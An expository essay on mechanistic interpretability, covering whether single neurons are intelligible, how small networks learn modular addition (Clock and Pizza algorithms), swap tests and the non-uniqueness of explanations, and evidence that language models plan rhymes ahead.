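Using neurons also leaves no error term. An autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, and whatever it misses goes into an error term that nobody can interpret. In these experiments, the error term could even become part of a circuit if it contributed enough.

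Arora and colleagues also studied a task where the model has to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as city to state, and changed the model's answer by changing those neurons.

This result did not require understanding any individual neuron. Two hundred neurons could control verb agreement even if each had five unrelated meanings, as long as only one came up in these sentences. The result removes one reason for preferring learned features, which is that circuits made of neurons would be too large to study. To support the claim that neurons are intelligible, it must be combined with evidence like that of Tigges and colleagues.

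### What counts as one meaning

Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

Recursive generalization makes this objection hard to avoid. In a word ladder, you change one letter at a time, so you can get from "cold" to its opposite, "warm", by way of "cord", "card" and "ward". Similarly, if a neuron counts as having one job whenever a chain of related offshoots connects its meanings, a long enough chain could make almost any mixture of meanings count as one job.

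Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are the same. He doesn't think much depends on this choice, and says it matters more why things share a neuron. He included a single figure because early reviewers felt they lacked a reference point without one.

He also argues, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that calling a neuron polysemantic is often more a claim about the observer than about the neuron, because it means that nobody has a good explanation yet. The "pr" neuron is a good example. But if researchers can always say of a confusing neuron that they haven't found its meaning yet, no neuron could count against the hypothesis.

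A blind test would help show whether the meanings people find in neurons are real. Researchers could create fake neurons by combining half of the passages that activate one neuron with half of those that activate an unrelated one. They would mix these with real neurons and ask people or AI agents to look for a single meaning in each. If the judges found one in 90% of the real neurons and 10% of the fakes, that would be persuasive evidence that most of the real neurons are intelligible. If they also found one in 80% of the fakes, the 90% would mainly reflect the judges' ability to invent explanations.

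Researchers can also compare neurons with random directions, which are random mixtures of many neurons. They can collect the passages that most activate a random direction and describe them just as they would for a neuron. Tigges and colleagues include a set of random-direction baselines in their work on modes. This comparison matters for any test of descriptions. An accuracy of 95% for neurons would be impressive if descriptions of random directions reached only 60%, but not if they reached 94%, because then almost any direction would look intelligible and neurons would have no special status.

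### Weak activations

The share of intelligible neurons also depends on how strong an activation must be for researchers to count it. Cammarata mentions a neuron that responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people related to him. He says that counting weak activations tends to add related meanings like these more than it makes a neuron unintelligible. When he considered only strong activations in some small samples, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

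Researchers can set the threshold in more than one way. Suppose one neuron is strongly active on one token in 10,000 and another on one token in ten. If researchers study the top 3% of tokens for each, they will see only strong activations of the second neuron, but 299 weak activations of the first for every strong one, which may make the first look unintelligible. They could instead study every activation above some fraction of the neuron's maximum, which would suit the first neuron better. Cammarata prefers to trust each neuron's natural range over any standard rule.

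Gated neurons produce some weak activations because of how they work, whether or not those activations matter. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so when gate·x is negative and up·x is −5, the activation is at most about 1.4, compared with about 25 when both are 5. Removing the weakest activations therefore tends to start with cases where gate·x and up·x are both negative.

Double-negative activations can be important. Gerstner and Schütze studied an "again" neuron that made sense only in light of its double-negative cases. Tigges and colleagues also discuss using double-negative activations to restore the model's reasoning, which suggests that an average rise in loss of 2.9% understates the harm to some capacities.

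Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that even if researchers understand part of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. Weak activations are one obvious place to look for the rest. Researchers can safely ignore them when working out what the Trump neuron is mostly for, but not when trying to rule out a hidden behaviour, at least until there is evidence that weak activations don't add up to anything important.

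### Unusual text

A neuron's description can also be incomplete because researchers didn't run the model on the right kind of text. testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's conclusions came from. A neuron may have one clear meaning in ordinary documents and do something else in the situations that matter most for safety.

The post lists several kinds of text that would make good tests. One is a prompt with a new pattern that the model has to learn on the spot, such as a list of observations from a randomly generated process followed by a request to predict the next one. Others are tokens known to make models behave oddly, gibberish, the system prompts and constitutions that developers emphasize in training, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules.

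Learning from the prompt is an especially good test of a neuron's description, because a prompt can give words new meanings. Suppose a prompt sets up a code in which "Titanic" means "yes" and "Lusitania" means "no". The Titanic neuron might still activate on "Titanic", so its description would pass a detection test. But the model would now be using that activation to represent an answer, which the description doesn't mention. Descriptions that still predicted a neuron's effects in prompts like this would be far more useful for anticipating new behaviour.

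Other researchers can now run some of these tests. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced the release of 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. But Testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques apply to those companies' unpublished architectures.

### If most neurons are intelligible

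If the criticisms turn out to be minor and most neurons do have a short, accurate description, researchers could start studying a model without first training an autoencoder on it. They could also build on one another's work more easily, because everyone who studies the same model has the same neurons, whereas two separately trained autoencoders may divide its activations into different features.

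Knowing what each neuron groups together might also help predict mistakes that nobody has thought to test for, as it did for CLIP's mistakes on images with written labels.

But even if a high percentage of neurons can be explained, the rest may still be important. If 3% of neurons are unexplained and spread evenly through the network, a circuit of 200 neurons will contain about six of them. They may instead be concentrated in computations that people find hard to describe, which could include the ones that safety researchers most want to understand.

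Even if single neurons were intelligible, learned features could still be useful. Several neurons might together represent something that none of them represents alone, and a feature could be a convenient way to refer to it.

Correct descriptions of every neuron could still leave the model's computation unexplained. After "The secretary near the cars", the verb should be "has", although the nearest noun is plural. Researchers might know that one neuron detects plural nouns and that another makes "has" more likely, without knowing how the model matches the verb to "secretary" instead of "cars".

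## Does knowing the parts give the algorithm?

Researchers can examine this question most closely in very small networks, where they can hope to explain every step of the computation. The best-studied example is a network that learned to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which leaves a remainder of 17. Hours on a clock add modulo 12 in the same way, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

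### A network that adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network eventually answered almost all the other pairs correctly, so it must have learned something more general than a list of answers. The researchers worked out the network's algorithm from its weights and activations.

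The network places each number on a circle. The number a goes at an angle of 2πka/113, where the frequency k is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. The network gives each possible answer c a score, which is roughly

score of c = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over a few frequencies k

A cosine is never larger than 1, and it equals 1 when the angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest possible score at every frequency.

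In principle, one frequency would be enough. But at k = 1, the wrong answer 18 scores 0.998, so a slight inaccuracy could make the network output it. At k = 40, 18 scores only about −0.61, but the wrong answer 82 scores 0.998. At every frequency, some wrong answers score nearly as high as the right one. These wrong answers differ between frequencies, so adding the scores from several frequencies separates the right answer from the rest.

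This network mainly uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, three of the possible answers to 50 + 80 get these scores:

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Frequencies 14 and 42 barely distinguish 25 from 17, but frequencies 35 and 52 do so easily.

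To compute these scores, the network needs the cosine and sine of the combined angle. If u is the angle of a and v is the angle of b, it can get the cosine from a standard identity:

cos(u + v) = cos u × cos v − sin u × sin v

A similar identity gives the sine. The attention heads and neurons together carry out the multiplications, at least approximately.

### What the neurons' descriptions leave out

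Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons each follow waves of a single frequency. For each of these neurons, a short formula of sines and cosines at that frequency captures more than 85% of the variation in its activation. When they replaced the activations of all 433 neurons with the formulas' values, the network's loss rose by only 3% and its accuracy didn't change.

These are excellent descriptions by the standards that researchers apply to neurons in language models. "This neuron follows a wave of frequency 42" is true and predicts much of the neuron's activity. But it doesn't mention addition, and it would equally fit a neuron in a network that subtracts, because the formula for cos(u − v) uses the same two products as the formula for cos(u + v), with a plus sign instead of a minus.

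Addition appears when the network combines many neurons. For frequency 14, one weighted sum of the neurons' activations comes to about

44.6 × cos u × cos v − 43.6 × sin u × sin v

which is very nearly 44 times the cosine of the combined angle. No single neuron has to compute this. The neurons' activations also contain terms that have nothing to do with a + b, and when Nanda and colleagues removed those terms, the loss fell by 77%. An accurate description of each neuron would therefore include some activity that the algorithm doesn't need.

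The algorithm does follow from the neurons together with the weights that combine them, and this is how Nanda and colleagues found it. But they also knew the network's task was addition, and they had to recognize the identity in a set of numbers. Someone with the same list of neurons and weights who didn't think of the identity would still not know how the network adds.

Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues explain a sudden improvement during training. The network memorized its training examples early on but answered new pairs badly until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it abruptly improved. The researchers measured how well the network would do at each point if it used only its five main frequencies. This measure began to improve long before the network's answers to new pairs did. The general algorithm had developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes,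 while the memorized answers still hid its effect. The researchers could define this measure only because they knew which frequencies the finished algorithm would use.

### Two algorithms for the same task

Other networks add perfectly in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. They call it the Pizza, and they use the name Clock for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues discovered.

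A 12-hour clock face shows the difference. To add 2 and 4, the Clock algorithm adds their angles, 60° and 120°, to get 180°, the position of 6. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the straight line between 2 and 4, which lies in the direction of 3, at 90°. Doubling this angle also gives 180°. The midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the same direction but nearer the centre, so it also gives 6, but less clearly. For 9 and 9, the midpoint is at 270°, which doubles to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, so the answer is again 6.

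The Pizza algorithm fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, even though the first pair adds up to 6 and the second to 8. The scores show this weakness:

Clock score of c = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, which is 30° on a clock face. The extra factor in the Pizza score is 0.87 for 2 and 4, 0.5 for 1 and 5, and 0 for 12 and 6. A network can make up for the low factors by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on another.

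Both kinds of network can reach 100% accuracy, so checking their answers would not distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues therefore removed all but one circle from a network of each kind. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 33% overall and to zero for some values of a − b, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. With three circles left, the Pizza network was 91% accurate and the Clock network was 100% accurate.

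Which algorithm a network learned depended on details such as its width and how much it could vary its attention. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms, and many used neither. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers in these experiments arranged the numbers in circles.

Descriptions of single neurons don't reveal which of the two algorithms a network uses. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared neurons from a Clock network, a Pizza network and a network with no attention. After they reordered the numbers so that each neuron had a frequency of 1, neurons from all three networks behaved much the same way.

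McCracken and colleagues think this is because all these networks use a single, more abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets you find a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

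The network's version of this is approximate. On the circle for frequency 14, the neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25, so a neuron might be active for a group of answers such as 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33. Neurons with other frequencies are active for other groups that include 17, and the network outputs the answer that the groups share. McCracken and colleagues found evidence of this in networks with up to four layers. They also predicted and confirmed that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

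So whether these networks use two algorithms or one depends on how much detail we want in the description of an algorithm. The distinction between Clock and Pizza helps predict which answers will go wrong when part of a network is missing. The more abstract account is better for predicting how many frequencies a new network will learn. This is much the same trade-off between depth and breadth that Sober describes.

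In this case the neurons look alike while the algorithms differ, at least at the level of detail that separates Clock from Pizza. This fits poorly with the expectation that a higher-level explanation will apply to more networks than a description of their neurons. Hu and colleagues cite studies with the opposite result, in which algorithms stayed fairly consistent across training and model size even though the components that carried them out changed. Researchers will have to find out case by case which level is more stable.

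### How the neurons add up to an integral

Nanda and colleagues had shown what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Each neuron can only add up its inputs and replace a negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that such neurons in Pizza networks together approximate an integral, the area under a curve.

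The standard way to approximate an area is to cover it with thin rectangles and add them up. In this network, each neuron acts as one rectangle. The neurons at a given frequency all follow the same wave, but each one's wave has a different shift, or phase, which we can call φ. Leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, the exact area is

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ × cos(w(a + b − c))

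where φ runs over a full circle. The first factor is the neuron's activation, and the second is how strongly the neuron favours answer c. The area is two thirds of the Clock score.

Suppose a, b and c are all 0, so c is the correct answer and the exact area is 0.667. With twelve neurons whose phases are 30° apart, the neuron at 0° contributes 1 × 1 = 1. The two at 30° on either side contribute 0.866 × 0.5 = 0.433 each, and the two at 60° contribute 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 each. The other seven contribute nothing because their activations are zero. The heights add to 1.366, and each rectangle is 2π/12 = 0.524 wide, so the area is about 0.715. With 24 neurons, the same calculation gives 0.678.

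The real network had 512 neurons spread over four main frequencies, and its approximation was off by 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also found that each neuron's output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase, as the 2φ in the formula requires. A careful catalogue of neurons would have recorded both phases, but nobody reading one entry would have known why the second was double the first, because the reason depends on what the neurons do together.

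Yip and colleagues tested their explanation by asking how much work it saves someone who wants to check the network. Without an explanation, you would have to run every possible pair of inputs. If the neurons approximate an integral, you can calculate an upper limit on their error from the weights alone. This limit was between 48% and 70% for the four frequencies. It guarantees something, but it is much larger than the actual error, and they acknowledge that they don't completely understand why the approximation is so good.

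A network's scores alone can suggest the wrong algorithm. The Clock formula captured 98% of the variation in this Pizza network's scores, while the Pizza formula captured 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a second, much weaker wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. The weaker wave helps most when a and b are nearly opposite each other, which is where the Pizza algorithm performs poorly. Describing each neuron only by its strongest wave would leave out this correction.

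Researchers were still working on this problem in 2026, when *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* again asked how a trained network uses its waves to add precisely and how training produces those waves from random weights. Getting this far took several teams years, even though the network had a single layer of neurons and everyone understood the task in advance.

### The swap test

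Researchers can rarely derive an algorithm from the weights of a larger network in this way. Instead, they can propose an algorithm and test whether the network behaves as if it were running it. These tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

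The usual test is to replace the value of an internal variable in one run with its value from another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and we think it first computes x + y and then adds z. We run it on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on (5, 4, 8), which gives 17. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activations that we think represent x + y with those from the second run. If we are right, the network should use 9 for x + y and answer 9 + 3 = 12.

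Other answers would suggest that the activations carry something else:

| What the swapped activations carry | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| y + z | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| x alone | 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 |
| All three numbers | 17 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 |

A single match could be luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. If 930 of 1,000 swaps match, the accuracy is 93%.

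Removing the activations would show at most that they matter. Hu and colleagues recommend finding out what the activations do by designing interventions for which competing accounts predict different results, as the accounts in the table do.

Before making a swap, researchers need a mapping between activations and variables. The simplest kind assigns whole neurons to each variable. A linear mapping can instead assign directions or planes that run across many neurons. For example, if two neurons have activations x and y, neither neuron alone represents x + y, but a direction across both does. Suppose the activations are 1 and 2 in the first run and add up to 9 in the second. To swap only the sum, we keep the first run's difference, x − y = −1, and set x + y to 9. This gives x = 4 and y = 5, a pair that occurred in neither run.

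The choice of mapping raises the dispute about neurons and features again. A researcher who allows only whole neurons assumes that the network keeps its variables in separate neurons, while one who allows linear mappings assumes that it keeps them in directions in the space of activations. More complicated mappings can bend and stretch this space in almost any way, so they can find variables that a network represents in a less orderly form.

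### How many explanations fit one network

Passing the swap test would be stronger evidence for an algorithm if no other algorithm could pass it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked whether only one could, in networks small enough to search for every possible explanation of a certain kind.

One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR in more than one way. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and returns 1 if both checks succeed. Another checks whether only input A is 1 and whether only input B is 1, and returns 1 if either check succeeds. The two algorithms always give the same answer but take different steps. For example, when both inputs are 1, the first algorithm's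 first check succeeds and its second fails, while both of the second algorithm's checks fail.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that could compute XOR without the rest of the network, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

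They also worked in the other direction, starting with the two algorithms above and looking for places in the network where each one passed every swap test. They found 159 mappings that passed, including some for each algorithm.

The problem got worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had a unique circuit interpretation.

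These counts somewhat overstate the problem. Many of the explanations differ only in where in the network they locate an algorithm. If a network does the same calculation in two places, an explanation that identifies one place and an explanation that identifies the other could both be right. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few chances to rule out a wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network to compute several functions at once, although the number stopped falling after about four functions. A language model has to do far more than that, but it also has far more neurons, and nobody knows which difference has the larger effect on the number of explanations.

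Researchers have run into the same problem outside such searches. McCracken and colleagues describe two teams that studied networks trained under identical conditions to combine permutations (reorderings of a list). One team concluded that the networks used an extended version of the Clock algorithm, but the other rejected this and concluded that the networks sorted the permutations into groups.

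### Mappings that fit anything

Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that fit particular small networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general and more worrying result. Under fairly mild assumptions, if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that solves a task will pass the swap test on any network that solves that task.

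The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell every input apart, and that some pattern of activations in each layer can produce any given output. Suppose we want to claim that our three-number network computes x + y, although it does something else. Because every input produces a different pattern of activations, a complicated enough mapping can recognize the pattern for (5, 4, 8) and label it "x + y = 9". When we make the swap, the mapping can supply a replacement pattern that makes the rest of the network output 12. The test then succeeds even though the mapping, rather than the network, did the addition.

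Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice as well as in theory. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the two names appear. With complicated mappings, the algorithm perfectly matched even untrained models, whose weights were random. An untrained model can't complete these sentences correctly, so it can't have been running an algorithm for doing so.

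Linear mappings gave more sensible results. In the largest model tested, the accuracy of the swaps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Even so, swaps with linear mappings sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model gave the right answer by itself, which suggests that these mappings can also perform part of the computation.

### Choosing among explanations

One reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear mappings. This is reasonable for transformers because attention heads and neurons start by taking dot products with the residual stream, so they can read a direction in one step. If reading a variable requires a long calculation that no part of the network performs, the network probably does not use that variable.

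But a network can also carry out a calculation over several layers, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks represent some concepts in ways that no linear mapping can capture. They lean towards linear mappings but say they can't formally justify this. Mappings that allow only whole neurons are stricter still, and they generally did worst in their experiments. Researchers who accepted only these mappings would have had to reject algorithms that directions across several neurons seemed to support.

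Another reply is to prefer simple explanations. This works only if we count the complexity of the mapping as well as that of the algorithm. An explanation of the addition network could list the correct label for each of the 12,769 pairs of inputs, but Nanda and colleagues explain it with only five frequencies and a formula. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity will settle the matter, since it seems arbitrary to reject an algorithm because it uses one more neuron than another. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuits still left several candidates.

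The test that Yip and colleagues used is a better measure of simplicity because it also covers what an explanation leaves out. Anything the explanation doesn't account for has to go into the error limit or be checked by running the network, so nobody can make an explanation look simpler by ignoring the difficult parts. However, the test requires mathematics that researchers have so far managed only for very small networks.

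Testing whether an explanation predicts new cases is usually more practical. When Sutter and colleagues tested their complicated mappings on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training, the mappings failed. A mapping that had found how a model represents the order of names should work for any names, but one that had memorized particular activation patterns would fail on new ones.

New cases are most useful when competing explanations predict different results for them. An intact network should add correctly whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, so testing thousands more additions would not show which one it uses. Removing all but one circle distinguishes the two algorithms because only the Pizza algorithm should then fail for certain differences between a and b.

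We could also accept that several explanations may be equally good. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network agree about everything we want to predict or change, we may have no reason to choose between them. This is less reassuring for AI safety, because two explanations can agree on every prompt in an experiment but disagree on a rare prompt that wasn't tested.

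### What this means for both sides

Supporters of low-level explanation don't need a mapping to find their units, since the network itself computes with neurons. But starting with these smallest parts didn't lead Méloux and colleagues to a single algorithm. They found 85 circuits, all consisting of the network's own neurons and connections.

Their results also bear on Cammarata's comparison of a network to a crossword, in which explaining one neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. They interpreted the neurons layer by layer and accepted an interpretation only if it fit those of the neurons feeding into it. The average circuit still had hundreds of interpretations that met this condition. Neurons in a language model respond to much more varied inputs, which should rule out more of the wrong interpretations, but researchers would have to show that only one remains.

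For supporters of higher-level explanation, the result from untrained models is the bigger problem. A flexible enough method of searching for a plan or a belief might find one in a network that has learned nothing. Researchers can guard against this by running the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is not evidence of a plan or a belief.

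Knowledge of neurons can also help researchers choose between algorithms that pass the same tests. The network that Yip and colleagues studied produced scores like those of the Clock algorithm, but they identified its algorithm as Pizza by separating the strong and weak waves inside its neurons. They could do this because earlier researchers had worked out both algorithms and what each would require the neurons to do.

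## Planning as a test

Researchers have studied planning through learned features, probes, and a network's own units and weights. This makes it a good case for comparing the three positions, as long as everyone means the same thing by planning.

To show that a network plans, researchers need evidence that it represents a later step early on, and that changing this representation changes the steps in between. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turn this into two conditions for language models. After reading n tokens, a model plans a word if it has a representation of that word that

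1. causes the model to write the word at position n + k, where k is greater than 1 (forward planning), and
2. causes it to write a context that leads up to the word (backward planning).

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows why the second condition is needed. A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so the representation doesn't affect what the model writes before "Austin".

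A successful probe can't establish either condition. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later tokens from its current activations, even though the model doesn't need to plan.

### Information that is useful later

Activations at one token often help a model with later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. With pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even though the next token doesn't require it. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and this happens to be useful later too. For example, to predict the next word of a recipe, a model has to represent that the topic is cooking, and the same information will help it ten words later.

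To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues changed how models are trained. Normally, when a model makes an error at one token, training also adjusts the computations at earlier tokens that contributed to it. Their method, myopic training, leaves out these adjustments, so it doesn't reinforce computations at one token for being useful at later ones. If a myopic model performs much worse than a normally trained model, pre-caching must matter for the task.

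They first tried this on an artificial task. A small transformer reads a series of random numbers, each with a switch that is on or off, and must output

sin(10x₁) + sin(10x₂) + … + sin(10x₁₀) if the switch is on

x if the switch is off

Here x is the current number and x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten before it. The efficient strategy is to compute sin(10x) as soon as each number arrives, even though that value is irrelevant to the current answer. Normally trained networks did this, and their error was between 0.003 and 0.1, depending on how often the switch was on. The myopic networks' error was between 0.97 and 1.26. A network that always answered zero would have an error of 1.26.

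In small language models such as GPT-2, however, Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching, so most of the information about later tokens seemed to be breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, such as one with 2.8 billion parameters.

A later test on Google's Gemma 2 also supported breadcrumbs over pre-caching. According to *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), the features that looked most like products of pre-caching contributed less to predicting later tokens than features with an immediate use did. How far ahead models carry information depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar mostly carried information about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths carried comparatively more about distant ones.

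Even clear evidence of pre-caching would not be evidence of planning. To plan a rhyme, a network would have to settle on a word and then write a line that leads to it. The network that stores sin(10x) has computed something it needs for a later answer, but it hasn't chosen that answer, and nothing it outputs in the meantime depends on what it stored.

### The carrot and the rabbit

The best-known evidence that a language model plans ahead comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The researchers asked it for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

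They traced this with a cross-layer transcoder, a second model that approximates the outputs of the MLPs using learned features, 30 million in this case. This let them work out which features influenced one another and the next word for a given prompt. Starting from "rabbit", they followed these influences back through the text.

Some of the most important features were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the final sound of "grab it" activated features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". These then promoted "rabbit" when the model reached the last word. The researchers had expected to find that the model improvised, with one group of features for the rhyme and another for the meaning both favouring "rabbit" at the end of the line.

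Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed or replaced the features for the planned words or the rhyme sound at the line break, the probabilities of the possible last words changed greatly. They also suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added those for "green", one token at a time, and this had an effect only at the line break.

The results so far are evidence of forward planning. The evidence for backward planning comes from the word "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit. The "rabbit" features at the line break helped produce "like", and when those features were suppressed, the model used a transition that suited "habit" instead.

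Researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems and let the model rewrite the whole second line. The new line ended with the added word in 70% of cases, which would be 35 of 50 lines if each poem received each word once. In one poem, the first line was about moonlight and ended in "light", and the model's original second line ended in "night". With "green" added, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, it described the path of a lone white rabbit.

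When "green" is added, each printed line ends in "green", even though it doesn't rhyme. This suggests that the feature does more than make the model write about green things, because a change of topic alone should sometimes have put the word earlier in the line. But these are selected successes, and it would be more convincing to count where the word appeared in all the lines, including the failures. One printed line with "rabbit" added ends in "a timid hare", so what the model plans may sometimes be closer to an idea than to a particular word.

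The method also failed often. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, either the model hadn't planned a word or the transcoder had no features for the word it planned. Across all the behaviours they studied, the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the rhyming example as proof that the mechanism exists, not as an estimate of how often the model uses it.

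### What the rhyme experiment supports

The experiment's units were learned features rather than neurons, so it doesn't show that knowing a network's neurons explains planning. The researchers also grouped related features by hand and intervened on whole groups. They chose the groups and labels before measuring the effects, so they are less likely to have adjusted the groups to get the results they wanted.

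Their explanation is also at a higher level. They describe the model as considering candidate words, favouring one and writing towards it. Someone could understand this without knowing how many features represent "rabbit" or which layers they are in.

Descriptions of the individual features omit the plan. The "green" feature responds to the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, so "green" is a reasonable label for it. It becomes part of a plan because it is active at the line break, several words before "green" could appear, and because later parts of the model use it to choose words. A list of neuron descriptions could omit the plan in the same way.

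But the experiment supports part of the argument for starting without a fixed list of concepts. The researchers didn't have to train a probe for planned words, and their hypothesis was wrong. If they had only tested for improvisation at the end of the line, they might have found features that fitted it and stopped there. However, they started from a particular behaviour and worked back from one word, which in Anderson's terms is analysis rather than synthesis.

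The scaffold argument fits the experiment best. The strongest evidence of planning comes from removing "rabbit" and adding "green" at a particular token, which the researchers could do only because they had features for both words. They didn't need to know how the neurons produce either feature.

The tracing method takes the model's attention as given, so it can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. A full account of the rhyme, at any level, would also have to explain how the model comes to attend to the end of the first line.

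The neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues traced could provide an alternative to learned features. But the case study they took from Lindsey and colleagues was the question about a city and its state's capital, not the poem. Answering that question requires an intermediate step, whereas planning requires the model to represent a later step and write towards it. Their success therefore makes a neuron-level explanation of the rhyme more plausible without providing one.

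### Rhyming with little planning

A model can rhyme well without planning far ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) points out that earlier poetry programs managed rhythm and rhyme with relatively simple tools. Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Like Lindsey and colleagues, they used transcoders to find features and trace their influence.

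The first task requires a plan only one word long. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because the word after it is "accountant". All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest never wrote "an", and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. On a similar task, some models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so the errors weren't due to a failure to find the later word.

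In the largest model, features for "accountant" were already active before the article. Removing such features made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and making them five times as strong helped a lot where models had been wrong. Neither change had much effect on cases that needed "a", perhaps because the model writes "a" by default.

To test whether the "accountant" features raise the score for "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened them while holding all the model's other features fixed. The benefit mostly disappeared, so the planned word seems to work largely through other features that choose the article.

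This meets both conditions for planning, but over a very short distance. To see whether the models planned whole lines, Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines of couplets. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time.

The model used a different method from Haiku's. It began the second line with little planning. As the line neared its end, features for the end of a line of poetry became active and made the model attend to the end of the first line. This gave it the sound it had to match, such as "-ayed", and it then chose a word with that sound.

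Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme sound at the end of the first line with one from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is good evidence of forward planning because they often failed to rhyme even without the replacement. The other words in the second line changed too, but this doesn't prove that the models were preparing for the new rhyme, because almost any disturbance might change those words.

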